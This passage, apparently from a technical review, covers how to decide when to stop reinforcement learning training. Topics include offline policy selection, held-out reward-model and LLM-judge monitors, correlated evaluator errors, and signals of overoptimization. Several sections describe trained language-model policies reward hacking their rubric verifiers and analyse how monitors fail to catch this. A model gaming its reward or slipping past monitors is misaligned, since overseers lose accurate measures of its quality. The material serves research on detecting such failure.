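4. Repeat with every other candidate in place of Q₂, and give Q₁ its worst result as its score.

The score of candidate Qᵢ is maxⱼ ‖Qᵢ − TᵢⱼQᵢ‖, where Tᵢⱼ replaces each target with its group average, and the candidate with the lowest score is chosen. Averaging removes much of the noise that distorts the squared TD error, and the candidates define the groups, so there is no need to choose another network. If one candidate is the optimal Q-function, its score is zero given enough data.

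The remaining setting is the width of the groups. If they are very narrow, each contains a single record and the score becomes the squared TD error again. Very wide groups mix situations that have little in common. Zhang and Jiang try a range of widths and keep the one that gives the lowest score.

On five Atari video games, BVFT with 50,000 recorded transitions ranked policies about as well as FQE did with a million. It did much worse on MuJoCo tasks, where actions are continuous. None of the methods without settings to tune consistently beat a random ranking there, because the Q-functions from training were poor. Zhang and Jiang therefore fitted new Q-functions with several FQE settings and used a variant of BVFT to choose among them. This did about as well as, or better than, the best single FQE setting, but FQE again used a million transitions, whereas the greenhouse log has about 17,500.

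BVFT's advantage may disappear when there is little data. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that with 3,200 transitions, BVFT and the squared TD error mostly led to the same choices.

### Selectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has concentrated on choosing the evaluator. Given one policy and several Q-functions that disagree about its value, the aim is to find the most accurate. Liu, Zhao and colleagues proposed LSTD-Tournament, which multiplies the TD error by another candidate's Q-value and averages the product, without squaring the error:

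score(Qᵢ) = maxⱼ |average of Qⱼ(s, a) · (Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γQᵢ(s′, π(s′)))|.

In the weather example, the correct Q-function's errors tonight, +20 and −20, now cancel because the multiplier is the same whichever weather follows. The wrong function's errors tomorrow, +10 on cloudy days and −10 on sunny ones, don't cancel because the multiplier differs between cloudy and sunny days.

Pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), from van der Laan and colleagues, uses the difference Qᵢ − Qⱼ as the multiplier. If Qⱼ is accurate, this difference nearly equals Qᵢ's error, so the test gives the most weight where Qᵢ is wrong. PBV also subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the difference, so that a very inaccurate Qⱼ doesn't distort the score of a good Qᵢ.

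The table shows the average error in a policy's estimated value when each method had 3,200 transitions for validation. The Hopper errors are in units of return. The last column covers 220 combinations of policy and dataset from DeepOPE, a harder benchmark. Its errors are fractions of the range of the policies' true values.

| Selector | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
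| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

Both new methods are clearly better than the squared TD error. But an error of 0.6 on DeepOPE is very large, since guessing the midpoint of the range for every policy would never be off by more than 0.5. The ranking could still be right if the errors were similar for every policy, but the estimates would not help decide whether a new policy beats the old controller.

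Van der Laan and colleagues also tested a version of PBV with importance weights. It had the lowest average error when about a tenth of the recorded trajectories came from the policy being evaluated, but a log from a single old controller contains no such trajectories.

SOReL, introduced in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025), estimates returns with an ensemble of learned dynamics models. It first tunes the models so that their error on the logged data is small and roughly matches the spread of their predictions. It then trains a policy in the ensemble and takes the median predicted return as the estimate. The estimates' average error was less than a quarter of FQE's.

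However, Fellows and colleagues collected datasets with broad coverage for this test. SOReL evaluates a policy in the same models used to train it, so if the logged data has narrow coverage, the estimate only repeats the proxy objective. An engineer could detect some errors from wide disagreement among the models, but not errors that the models share. A companion method, TOReL, uses such models to tune other training algorithms, and it matched or outperformed selection by off-policy evaluation.

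### Is choosing easier than evaluating?

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, choosing the best policy from logged data is as hard as estimating a policy's value, even though picking a clear winner doesn't require a precise estimate. They did this by showing how any reliable method for choosing policies can be used to estimate a policy's value.

A selector that picks the better of two policies can also be used to estimate what one policy is worth. Suppose the engineer knows only that a policy earns between 0 and 128 euros per week. She invents a second policy that ends the week at once and collects a fixed 64 euros, then has the selector choose between the two. If it picks the real policy, that policy earns more than 64 euros, so she raises the payment to 96 and runs the selector again. If it picks the payment, she lowers the payment to 32. After seven rounds she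 knows the policy's value to within 1 euro, and she needs no new records because she sets the payment herself. A selector that needed much less data than off-policy evaluation would therefore make off-policy evaluation possible with that smaller amount of data, which earlier proofs rule out in the worst case.

With A actions, H steps and a tolerated regret of ε, the number of episodes needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as A^(H−1)/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For a heater with two settings, chosen hourly in episodes that last one day, A^(H−1) is about 8.4 million days before dividing by ε².

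Many real problems are much easier than this. If all the candidates are equally good, any choice is right. If there is enough data to evaluate the policies, there is nearly enough to choose among them, because the extra data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The table shows what each method requires of the logged data and the candidates.

| Method | What the log must cover | What the candidates must include |
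|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | The actions the candidates would take | No requirement |
| FQE | The states and actions the candidates would reach | No requirement |
| Bellman error | The same, and those an optimal policy would reach | A nearly optimal Q-function |
| BVFT | Even broader coverage | The optimal Q-function, at least approximately |

FQE also needs a network that can represent the right values. Bellman-error methods have stricter requirements, which the engineer usually can't check.

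These methods do have one practical advantage, which is that they can be tuned with ordinary validation error. Liu and colleagues use this in a selector called IBES, which trains a network to predict the TD error from the state and action. The network can't predict the noise from the weather, so its output is close to the true violation of the Bellman equation. The regression targets stay fixed during training, so validation error is enough to choose the network's size.

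On small control tasks, IBES often did better than FQE when data were scarce, and FQE did better when the log was large but contained no near-optimal behaviour. The most consistent results came from using FQE to shortlist ten policies and IBES to pick one of them.

### Rising and falling Q-values

A developer who trains a single policy directly on a log may want a simpler signal for when to stop. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, propose one for conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns a Q-function by minimizing

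½ · (average squared TD error) + α · (average Q of actions the policy favours − average Q of recorded actions).

The second term lowers the value of actions the policy favours and raises the value of recorded ones, much as the conservative surrogates of Trabucco and colleagues do for designs. The developer tracks the average Q-value over the recorded state-action pairs. If it rises and then falls, she takes the last checkpoint at the peak. Kumar and colleagues argue that after the peak, the penalty has lowered the value of other actions so much that the recorded ones score highest in almost every state, and the policy drifts back towards the behaviour in the log.

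They support this with a theorem about a simplified version of CQL. The penalty cancels out when averaged over the recorded actions. If f is the average Q-value and r̄ the average recorded reward, one update changes f by

[r̄ − (1 − γ)f] + γ · [average of (highest Q in the state − Q of the recorded action)].

The second bracket is never negative. The first is positive while f is below r̄/(1 − γ), the return of the recorded behaviour. A fall can therefore begin only after the average Q-value has risen above that return. This does not show that the true return peaks at the same time, and Kumar and colleagues call their guidelines heuristic.

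The rule was tested on a real robot arm picking up an object and placing it. The log contained 200 attempts by a scripted policy that succeeded 35% of the time. The average Q-value rose and fell, and the rule selected epoch 50. The table shows successes in nine trials.

| Training method | Epoch 50 | Epoch 75 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| CQL with an added regularizer | 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

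The rule picked the best of the four CQL checkpoints, although the difference between 7 and 4 successes could easily be due to chance. The regularizer, which limits how much information the Q-network can use about each state, stopped the Q-values from falling. With the regularizer, the choice of checkpoint after epoch 50 hardly mattered.

Training can go badly even when the Q-values don't fall. On two other robot tasks, opening a drawer and putting a lid on a pot, the Q-values never fell, yet the policies failed all 12 trials of each. The TD error was large, which suggested that the network was too small. With a larger network, the robot succeeded in 8 of 12 trials on one task and 9 of 12 on the other.

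The signal also depends on α. If α is too large, the penalty drags the Q-values down, as it does in overfitting. If α is too small, the Q-values may keep rising because the Q-function overestimates the value of unfamiliar actions. Kumar and colleagues used α = 1 throughout their main experiments and tested the workflow only on CQL and one related method, BRAC.

In methods without a penalty, a high Q-value can indicate a poor policy. In the experiments by Paine and colleagues, D4PG's Q-values were highest on the humanoid tasks, where its policies were worst. A developer should therefore test selection by Q-value on each new algorithm before relying on it.

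### Picking at random

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues ran a harder test on Atari games that closely resembles choosing a checkpoint. They took a million recorded transitions from Breakout and from Seaquest, used half to train policies with CQL and kept the other half for selection. The candidates differed only in penalty strength and number of training steps. One set had trained for 50,000 to 500,000 steps, the other for 550,000 to a million. Over five repetitions, neither FQE nor IBES consistently beat picking a policy at random.

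FQE's results varied widely with the data used to fit it. On Breakout's early set, IBES tended to choose policies with very little training. These policies still had small Q-values, which made their Bellman errors small however good the policies were. As a stopping rule, IBES would have ended training far too soon.

This is less favourable than Zhang and Jiang's Atari results, where BVFT clearly beat a random ranking. Their candidates also differed in network architecture and learning rate, which probably made the good ones easier to tell from the bad. Checkpoints from a single run may be harder to tell apart.

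When the proxy has been overoptimized, picking a checkpoint at random can work better than picking the one with the highest proxy return. In the invented greenhouse run, the seven checkpoints earn 120 euros a week on average, but the one with the highest proxy return earns only 112. An offline selector is worth using only if its choices earn more than the 120 euros a week expected from a random pick.

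*NFQ2.0* (2025) reached a similar conclusion on a much simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart. Learning from the log worked well, but the real problem was "blindly" finding the best policy and the right moment to stop. The paper suggests watching the Q-values and then continuing with real trials. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a limited budget of such trials among policies trained offline.

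## Can an evaluator the optimizer never sees show when to stop?

A second evaluator can score anything the policy produces, including behavior that can't be scored from logged records. A developer trains the policy on one reward model and periodically scores the current checkpoint with another model, called a held-out evaluator or monitor, that never supplies any reward. She stops when the monitor's score stops rising and keeps the checkpoint where it peaked. In the greenhouse, the monitor could be a second dynamics model that the engineer uses only to predict the return of each saved policy.

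An optimizer favors outputs that the model it optimizes against overrates. If a second model, which the optimizer never sees, makes different mistakes, its score will not rise as those outputs become more common. In simulated training runs, *EvalStop*, which waits for consecutive declines in such a score, detected reward hacking with 98% precision and wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy runs. These simulations don't show whether a real monitor's score would fall when the true objective does.

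### Splitting the preference data

The easiest way for a developer to get a second evaluator is to train one on data they already have. A commenter on an AI safety forum proposed testing this with a gold reward model that labels a limited number of comparisons. The experimenter would train two reward models on different samples of these comparisons, use one for training and the other for early stopping, and look for the split that gives the highest gold score. The split involves a trade-off, because every comparison given to the stopping model makes the training model a little worse. The commenter also suggested giving the stopping model harder data, such as adversarially altered responses.

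Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their comparisons in half and trained separate preference models on each half, at seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the first half's models and scored them with the second half's. The two scores were close early in training and then diverged, with the held-out score lower. Larger preference models were more robust.

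The held-out score may still be rising when the two scores diverge, so divergence alone is not a reason to stop. Bai and colleagues also warned that the two models might fail in the same way, which would make the comparison inconclusive.

*Dataset Featurization* (2025) repeats the split with best-of-n. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, the two models' scores diverged only slightly, and only when n was large. On SHP, another preference dataset, they diverged once n reached about four. The small gap on HH-RLHF is hard to interpret because two models can agree when both are right or when both make the same mistakes.

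### How much of the gap stays hidden

A little algebra shows what shared errors do. Let X be the true value of an output. The training proxy scores it as X + S + U and the monitor as X + S + V, where S is the error they share, and U and V are errors that only one of them makes. Suppose all four terms are independent and normal. Selecting outputs for a higher proxy score then raises any other quantity in proportion to its covariance with the proxy:

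true gain per unit of proxy gain = Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(S) + Var(U)]

monitor gain per unit of proxy gain = [Var(X) + Var(S)] / [Var(X) + Var(S) + Var(U)].

With variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for X, S and U, one unit of proxy gain brings 0.5 of true gain but raises the monitor's score by 0.75, so the monitor misses half of the gap between proxy and true gain. V appears in neither formula because the optimizer never selects on it. It only adds noise, which averages out over many outputs.

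The hidden share is Var(S)/[Var(S) + Var(U)]. If the two evaluators' errors are equally large, this equals the correlation between the errors, which researchers can measure. (If they aren't, the hidden share is the correlation times the ratio of the monitor's error to the proxy's, both as standard deviations.)

Independent normal errors never produce a peak, so the table uses the invented greenhouse run to show how the hidden share affects a stopping point. It adds two monitors to the run, one that misses half of the gap between proxy and true return and one that misses three quarters.

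| Policy updates | True return | Monitor that misses half | Monitor that misses three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 95 | 98 |
| 100 | 116 | 123 | 127 |
| 200 | 130 | 140 | 145 |
| 300 | 135 | 150 | 157 |
| 400 | 133 | 154 | 164 |
| 500 | 125 | 153 | 167 |
| 600 | 112 | 149 | 168 |

The first monitor peaks at 400 updates instead of 300, which costs the grower only 2 euros a week. The second is still rising when training ends, and by then the grower is losing 23 euros a week. A monitor can therefore share much of the proxy's error and still be useful, but if it shares too much, it gives no warning.

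Shared error of this kind can only make the developer stop too late. A clear fall in the monitor's score is therefore good evidence that the peak has passed, but a continued rise is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. A monitor too weak to recognize real improvements is an exception, because its score may level off while the policy is still getting better.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the developer can't estimate S from the evaluators' scores alone, however many evaluators she has. Adding an amount to an output's supposed true value and subtracting the same amount from every evaluator's error on that output leaves the scores unchanged. If two greenhouse models both predict 150 euros, the plan may be worth 150, or it may be worth 130 with both models 20 too high. Only information from outside the evaluators can show which is true.

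For the same reason, a larger panel of monitors helps less than it seems to. If each of J evaluators has the shared error S and a private error of variance Var(V), the error of their average has variance

Var(S) + Var(V)/J,

while their average disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores around the panel's mean, is Var(V)·(J − 1)/J. The disagreement doesn't depend on S. More members shrink only the private part, which a developer could also reduce by scoring more outputs. An ensemble of reward models is a better monitor than one model only if its members share less with the training proxy, so it makes more sense to look for one unusual evaluator than for five similar ones.

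### How much do evaluators share?

Early work on reward-model ensembles used them as the reward being optimized, but the results are also relevant to monitors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds, then optimized either the lowest of the five scores or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. A larger reward model supplied the gold score. With best-of-n, they saw no overoptimization up to n = 12,500, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, although the plain mean did overoptimize with those labels. So in this synthetic setting, when one model badly overrated a response, usually at least one of the others didn't.

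Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got a less favourable result with human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on validation data. They then picked responses with one reward model and scored those responses with the others. Reward models that shared a pretrained base with the one that picked the responses gave them higher scores than reward models with a different base, and this difference persisted at larger model sizes. A monitor that shares a pretrained base with the training proxy therefore reveals less of the gap than one with a different base.

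An evaluator can also miss some reward hacking if it was trained on the same preference data as the reward model being optimized. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their trained policies with a larger reward model fine-tuned on the same comparisons, and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen them. The PaLM 2 evaluations showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point.

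Every member of the ensemble shared some errors. About 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data used a list format. After training, roughly 50% of the policy's responses did, whether it was trained against the ensemble or against any of three individual members. In a summarization task, training against the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries. The researchers think the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction once the policy leaves the training data. If so, no monitor from the same group would detect the error.

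Most newer measurements are of language models acting as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses, then measured how strongly the judges' errors correlated. The table shows the average correlations on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers.

| Pair of judges | Error correlation |
|---|---|
| Same open-weight model, two training seeds | 0.36 to 0.39 |
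| Two Gemini models | 0.40 |
| Frontier models from different providers | 0.42 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok only | 0.56 |
| One frontier model, one open-weight model | 0.07 |

By the algebra above, a correlation of 0.4 to 0.56 between equally accurate judges would hide roughly half of the gap. Choosing a frontier monitor from another company made no difference here, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more correlation between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

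Pairing a frontier judge with an open-weight one looks far better, with a hidden share of only about a tenth after allowing for the open-weight judges' larger errors. But the open-weight judges were wrong on about a third of the comparisons. If such a judge errs at random, a 10-point rise in a policy's true win rate shows up as a rise of about 3 points, so the developer needs many more comparisons to find the peak.

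These correlations all come from fixed responses that no optimizer had selected to score well with a judge, so the share could differ on the outputs that training produces. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models agreed less about the policy's outputs as training went on, which suggests that the optimizer heavily exploits private errors. The spread of lists shows that it also exploits shared ones.

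Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may not buy much. If two evaluators wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two monitors each err 20% of the time, they err together 9.8% of the time when the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and 8.2% when it is 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations within and across model families, respectively, using simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The measured joint error rates were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of classifier, pairing across families made joint errors slightly more common. Choosing a more accurate monitor can help more than choosing one from a more distantly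 related model.

They also found a way to detect some shared errors without any labels. Two opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", can't both be true, so if both evaluators accept both claims, they must share an error. This is consistent with the proof by Afrin and Shihab, because the logical relation between the claims supplies the outside information. The test misses cases where both evaluators accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is how a consistent evaluator makes most of its errors.

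Panels of judges have the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item in the whole set. Even a different kind of evaluator may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized decision model.

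### A panel that watches a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used held-out evaluators to follow complete training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". A language model, the training verifier, judged which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met.

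The researchers compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The monitor was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which graded the same responses with the same rubrics but never supplied reward. On the starting model's responses, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong one agreed on 92% in both subjects.

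Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues computed an exploitation rate, which is the share of newly credited criteria, by rubric weight, that all three panel members rejected. A criterion was newly credited if the training verifier credited it at the current check but not at the previous one. If the verifier newly credits criteria worth 100 points and all three panel members reject criteria worth 39 of those points, the rate is 39%.

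The rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science with the weak verifier. With the strong verifier, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise with the weak verifier in medicine, so a more capable policy didn't solve the problem.

The exploitation rate is useful as a warning, but it doesn't reliably show when to stop. It counts only new credits, while the panel's reward also depends on criteria the policy has stopped meeting. Part of the rise in the rate may also be noise. An error-prone verifier wrongly credits some criteria at every check, and these errors make up a larger share of the new credits once real improvement slows.

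The panel's own reward is the better guide to the peak. The table compares it with scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark that uses physician-written rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Step | Panel reward, weak verifier | HealthBench, weak verifier | HealthBench, strong verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
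| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 300 | 0.369 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak verifier, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost about 19% of its gain by step 450. (The paper reports 25%, but its scores give 19%.) The training verifier's reward was highest at or near the end, so it could not have shown when to stop. The panel's reward was equally high at steps 250 and 350. Stopping at 250 would have given up about 2% of the HealthBench gain, and stopping at 350 about 10%. The panel was somewhat late, as expected from the algebra, but much better than the training verifier. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact steps could easily differ in another run. Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so the researchers also propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which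 is computed from the policy's own probabilities.

The panel members seem to resemble one another more than they resemble human experts, which suggests they were not fully independent. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97% of criteria. Compared with medical and science experts on a different set of responses, each scored only about 80% on a measure that gives passes and failures equal weight. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and experts disagree among themselves. The strong training verifier also scored about 80% on this measure, so the panel was not clearly more accurate than the verifier it was checking.

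The verifiers also made nearly the same mix of mistakes, although the weak one gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one. The most common mistake, a third of all cases, was to credit a response that met only one of two required conditions.

### The same judges with a different question

A monitor can be accurate and still miss the problem if it measures the same thing as the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier with the starting model's answers. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

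| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, and about 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could go wrong is much harder than listing the facts it should mention. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

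In the algebra, whatever the rubric leaves out belongs to S for every evaluator that uses the rubric, however capable. HealthBench has this problem too. Its score for the strong-verifier run rose until step 350 and then held roughly steady, although judges who compared answers to HealthBench's questions without a rubric slightly preferred the starting model's. Three quarters of HealthBench's rubric weight also goes to criteria that reward including content.

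The judges without a rubric aren't the true objective either. They were told to count false claims and mark down padding, which favours short answers, and some patients might prefer longer, more complete ones. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, because all three judges found it.

An evaluator that measures something different from the training score can still mislead. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for self-praise to a judge's score and trained a small model on the combined score. The model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, against 33.3 for one trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses to general prompts, it scored 10.5 and the other model 8.5. A developer who used Arena-Hard as the monitor would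 have kept the wrong model. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also favours self-praise.

### How a monitor loses its independence

A developer with a good monitor will want to add it to the reward, but doing so can stop it from working as a monitor. Suppose she trains on the average of the two evaluators from the algebra, X + S + (U + V)/2, and V has a variance of 0.5, like U. The new proxy is better than the old one, because each unit of proxy gain brings 0.57 of true gain instead of 0.5. But the optimizer now selects on V as well, so the former monitor's score rises by 1.0 for each unit of proxy gain and no longer shows any of the gap between proxy gain and true gain.

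She could bring in a third evaluator with the same shared error, but it would miss two thirds of the gap instead of half, because averaging has removed some of the private error and left shared error as a larger fraction of what remains. Putting an ensemble into the reward may well be the right choice, as the results of Coste and colleagues suggest, but the evaluators in it can then no longer serve as independent checks on when to stop.

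Keeping the monitor out of the reward protects it only partly, because the developer can still optimize against it by choosing checkpoints. If she tries ten training settings, saves ten checkpoints from each and deploys the one with the highest monitor score, that score will tend to overestimate the checkpoint's quality, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Scoring more outputs won't remove the overestimate if the monitor is biased, for example toward lists, because a policy that writes many lists will get a high score on every batch.

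Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, picking the best of K candidates overstates its value by at most √(2 ln K) standard deviations on average. For 100 checkpoints, that is about 3 standard deviations. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the bound by only 1.7. Deciding once when to stop a run therefore puts little optimization pressure on the monitor, far less than thousands of gradient updates on its score would.

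Repeated tuning is riskier because each new candidate depends on earlier monitor scores. The developer sees that a higher learning rate raised the score, tries a still higher one, and gradually moves towards policies that the monitor overrates. The bound still applies, but only if the monitor's errors on each new candidate average zero and stay as small as before, given everything she has already seen. She can't confirm from the monitor's scores that these conditions hold.

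She can reduce the damage by fixing the stopping rule before training begins and using a different monitor for each round of tuning. She also needs a separate, unused evaluator to report how good the final policy is, and its score will still include any error it shares with the others.

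## Can warning signs in the policy or its evaluator show when to stop?

A good independent evaluator is hard to find, and scoring every checkpoint with one can take a lot of resources. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of overoptimization that are easier to measure, using the policy's probabilities, the reward model's internal representation of answers, and how small edits change a score. Some have also asked the policy directly about the tests it is trained to pass.

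### Answers with and without the rubric

The self-internalization gap, which Mahmoud and colleagues proposed as a cheaper alternative to their panel of frontier models, needs only the policy and the rubrics. At each checkpoint, the developer does the following for 300 questions:

1. Show the policy the question and its rubric, and sample ten answers.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer with the rubric in view.
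3. Remove the rubric and compute the same figure for the same answers.
4. Subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and average the differences.

The result is normally negative because the policy could see the rubric when it wrote the answers. If the log-probability averages −0.6 per token with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3, and the rubric makes a typical token about 1.35 times as likely. As the policy learns to do what the rubric requires without being shown it, the gap shrinks towards zero. If the policy learns to fool the verifier instead, rubric-guided answers need not become more likely, and the gap should stall or widen. The developer keeps the checkpoint with the gap closest to zero.

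Across four training runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because most quantities that rise during training correlate with one another. In the invented greenhouse run, for example, proxy return has a correlation of 0.96 with true return over the first 400 updates, even though true return peaks at update 300.

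The position of the gap's peak is a better test. In all four runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. With the weak verifier, it peaked in mid-training, well before the training reward did. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, the gap and the panel's reward peaked together for the 7B and 14B policies, and the gap peaked 75 steps earlier for the 32B policy. Choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13% in panel reward. Choosing it by the training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81%, so a poor choice didn't reduce the panel reward much in these runs either.

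Mahmoud and colleagues also ruled out two uninteresting explanations for why the gap closed. The panel's scores for the rubric-guided answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, so the gap didn't close because those answers were getting worse. Longer answers don't explain it either, because medical answers grew more with the weak verifier (4.1 times, against 2.8 times with the strong one), yet the gap stalled with the weak one.

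The signal fails when the rubric leaves something out. With the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end of training, so a developer who relied on it would not have stopped early. Yet when the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the starting model's medical answers. The panel reward used to validate the gap came from the same rubrics, so the validation could not have revealed this problem. There is also no obvious way to apply the method to a greenhouse model or an ordinary reward model, because neither has written criteria to show the policy.

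### Answers far from the starting distribution

A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, its latent representation, before it computes a score. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model with a short representation, 128 numbers in the best setting. The training penalizes information in the representation that doesn't help predict which answer people prefer. When they optimized policies against an ordinary reward model and passed the answers through their model, the representations of overoptimized answers usually lay far from those of the starting model's answers.

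Their Cluster Separation Index measures this. The developer groups the current policy's answers into clusters, finds the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the starting model, multiplies by the number of answers in the cluster, and adds up the results:

CSI = Σᵢ (answers in cluster i) × (distance from its centre to the nearest starting answer).

Suppose 1,000 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.2, so the index is 200. If 100 of them later form a separate cluster at a distance of 15, the index rises to 900 × 0.2 + 100 × 15 = 1,680.

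The automatic stopping rule compares the latest change in the index with the average of all earlier changes, and ends training when the ratio exceeds 10. It suits the pattern that Miao and colleagues saw on a set of prompts asking for help, where the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. But if the index rose by the same amount at every check, the ratio would stay at 1 and the rule would never end training. The rule can also end training too soon, since a first change of 5 followed by a second of 60 already gives a ratio of 12.

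Another weakness of the published pseudocode is that it treats all the isolated answers that fit no cluster as one cluster, because the clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, gives them the same label. If these answers scatter in opposite directions, their centre may lie among ordinary answers, and they will barely change the index.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the clusters with a statistical test. The Mahalanobis distance D measures how far an answer lies from the average starting answer, relative to how much the starting answers vary in that direction:

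D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ),

where s is the answer's representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting answers' representations. If those are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that a starting answer would lie at least as far out. The Mahalanobis Outlier Proportion is the share of the policy's answers for which this probability is below 1%.

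For example, suppose the representation has two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An answer 2 units from the mean in the first number has D² = 1, and 61% of starting answers have a D² at least that large. An answer 2 units from the mean in the second number has D² = 16, and it counts as an outlier because only about 0.03% of starting answers have a D² at least that large.

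### Does distance signal harm or only change?

Both papers checked their measures against labels from GPT-4, which marked answers as overoptimized if they were excessively cautious, missed the user's intent or repeated themselves. In the 2024 paper, the outliers matched these labels on 16 datasets. The 2025 paper repeated the comparison with four language models and 15 datasets, and also tracked win rates against the starting model. With an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, and win rates fell in the later stages.

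So in these runs, distance usually signaled harm. But the reward is computed from the same representation, so a policy that raises its InfoRM reward must also move in that space. An improvement goes unflagged only if the better answers still resemble some that the starting model already gave. That is plausible when the starting model is a competent chatbot and the failures are as crude as endless repetition. If the starting policy is poor, good answers may be outliers too. In the greenhouse, a policy that controls humidity much better than the old controller might look as abnormal as one that shuts the vents.

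The choice of representation also matters, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's latent space did not reliably correspond to overoptimized answers. A developer who trains against an ordinary reward model must therefore train InfoRM as well, which adds a second learned model of the same preferences, even if she never looks at its scores. An answer containing a plausible falsehood might also have the same representation as a true one, in which case neither measure would detect it.

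A stopping rule based on the outlier share may also trigger after the best checkpoint has passed, because the share rises only once the policy is producing many unusual answers. Miao and colleagues acknowledged some delay in their index. They also used the Mahalanobis distance as a penalty during training, which raised win rates further. The outlier share stayed low in those runs, but that is weak evidence of safety because the policy was being trained to keep it low.

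### Stress-testing the score

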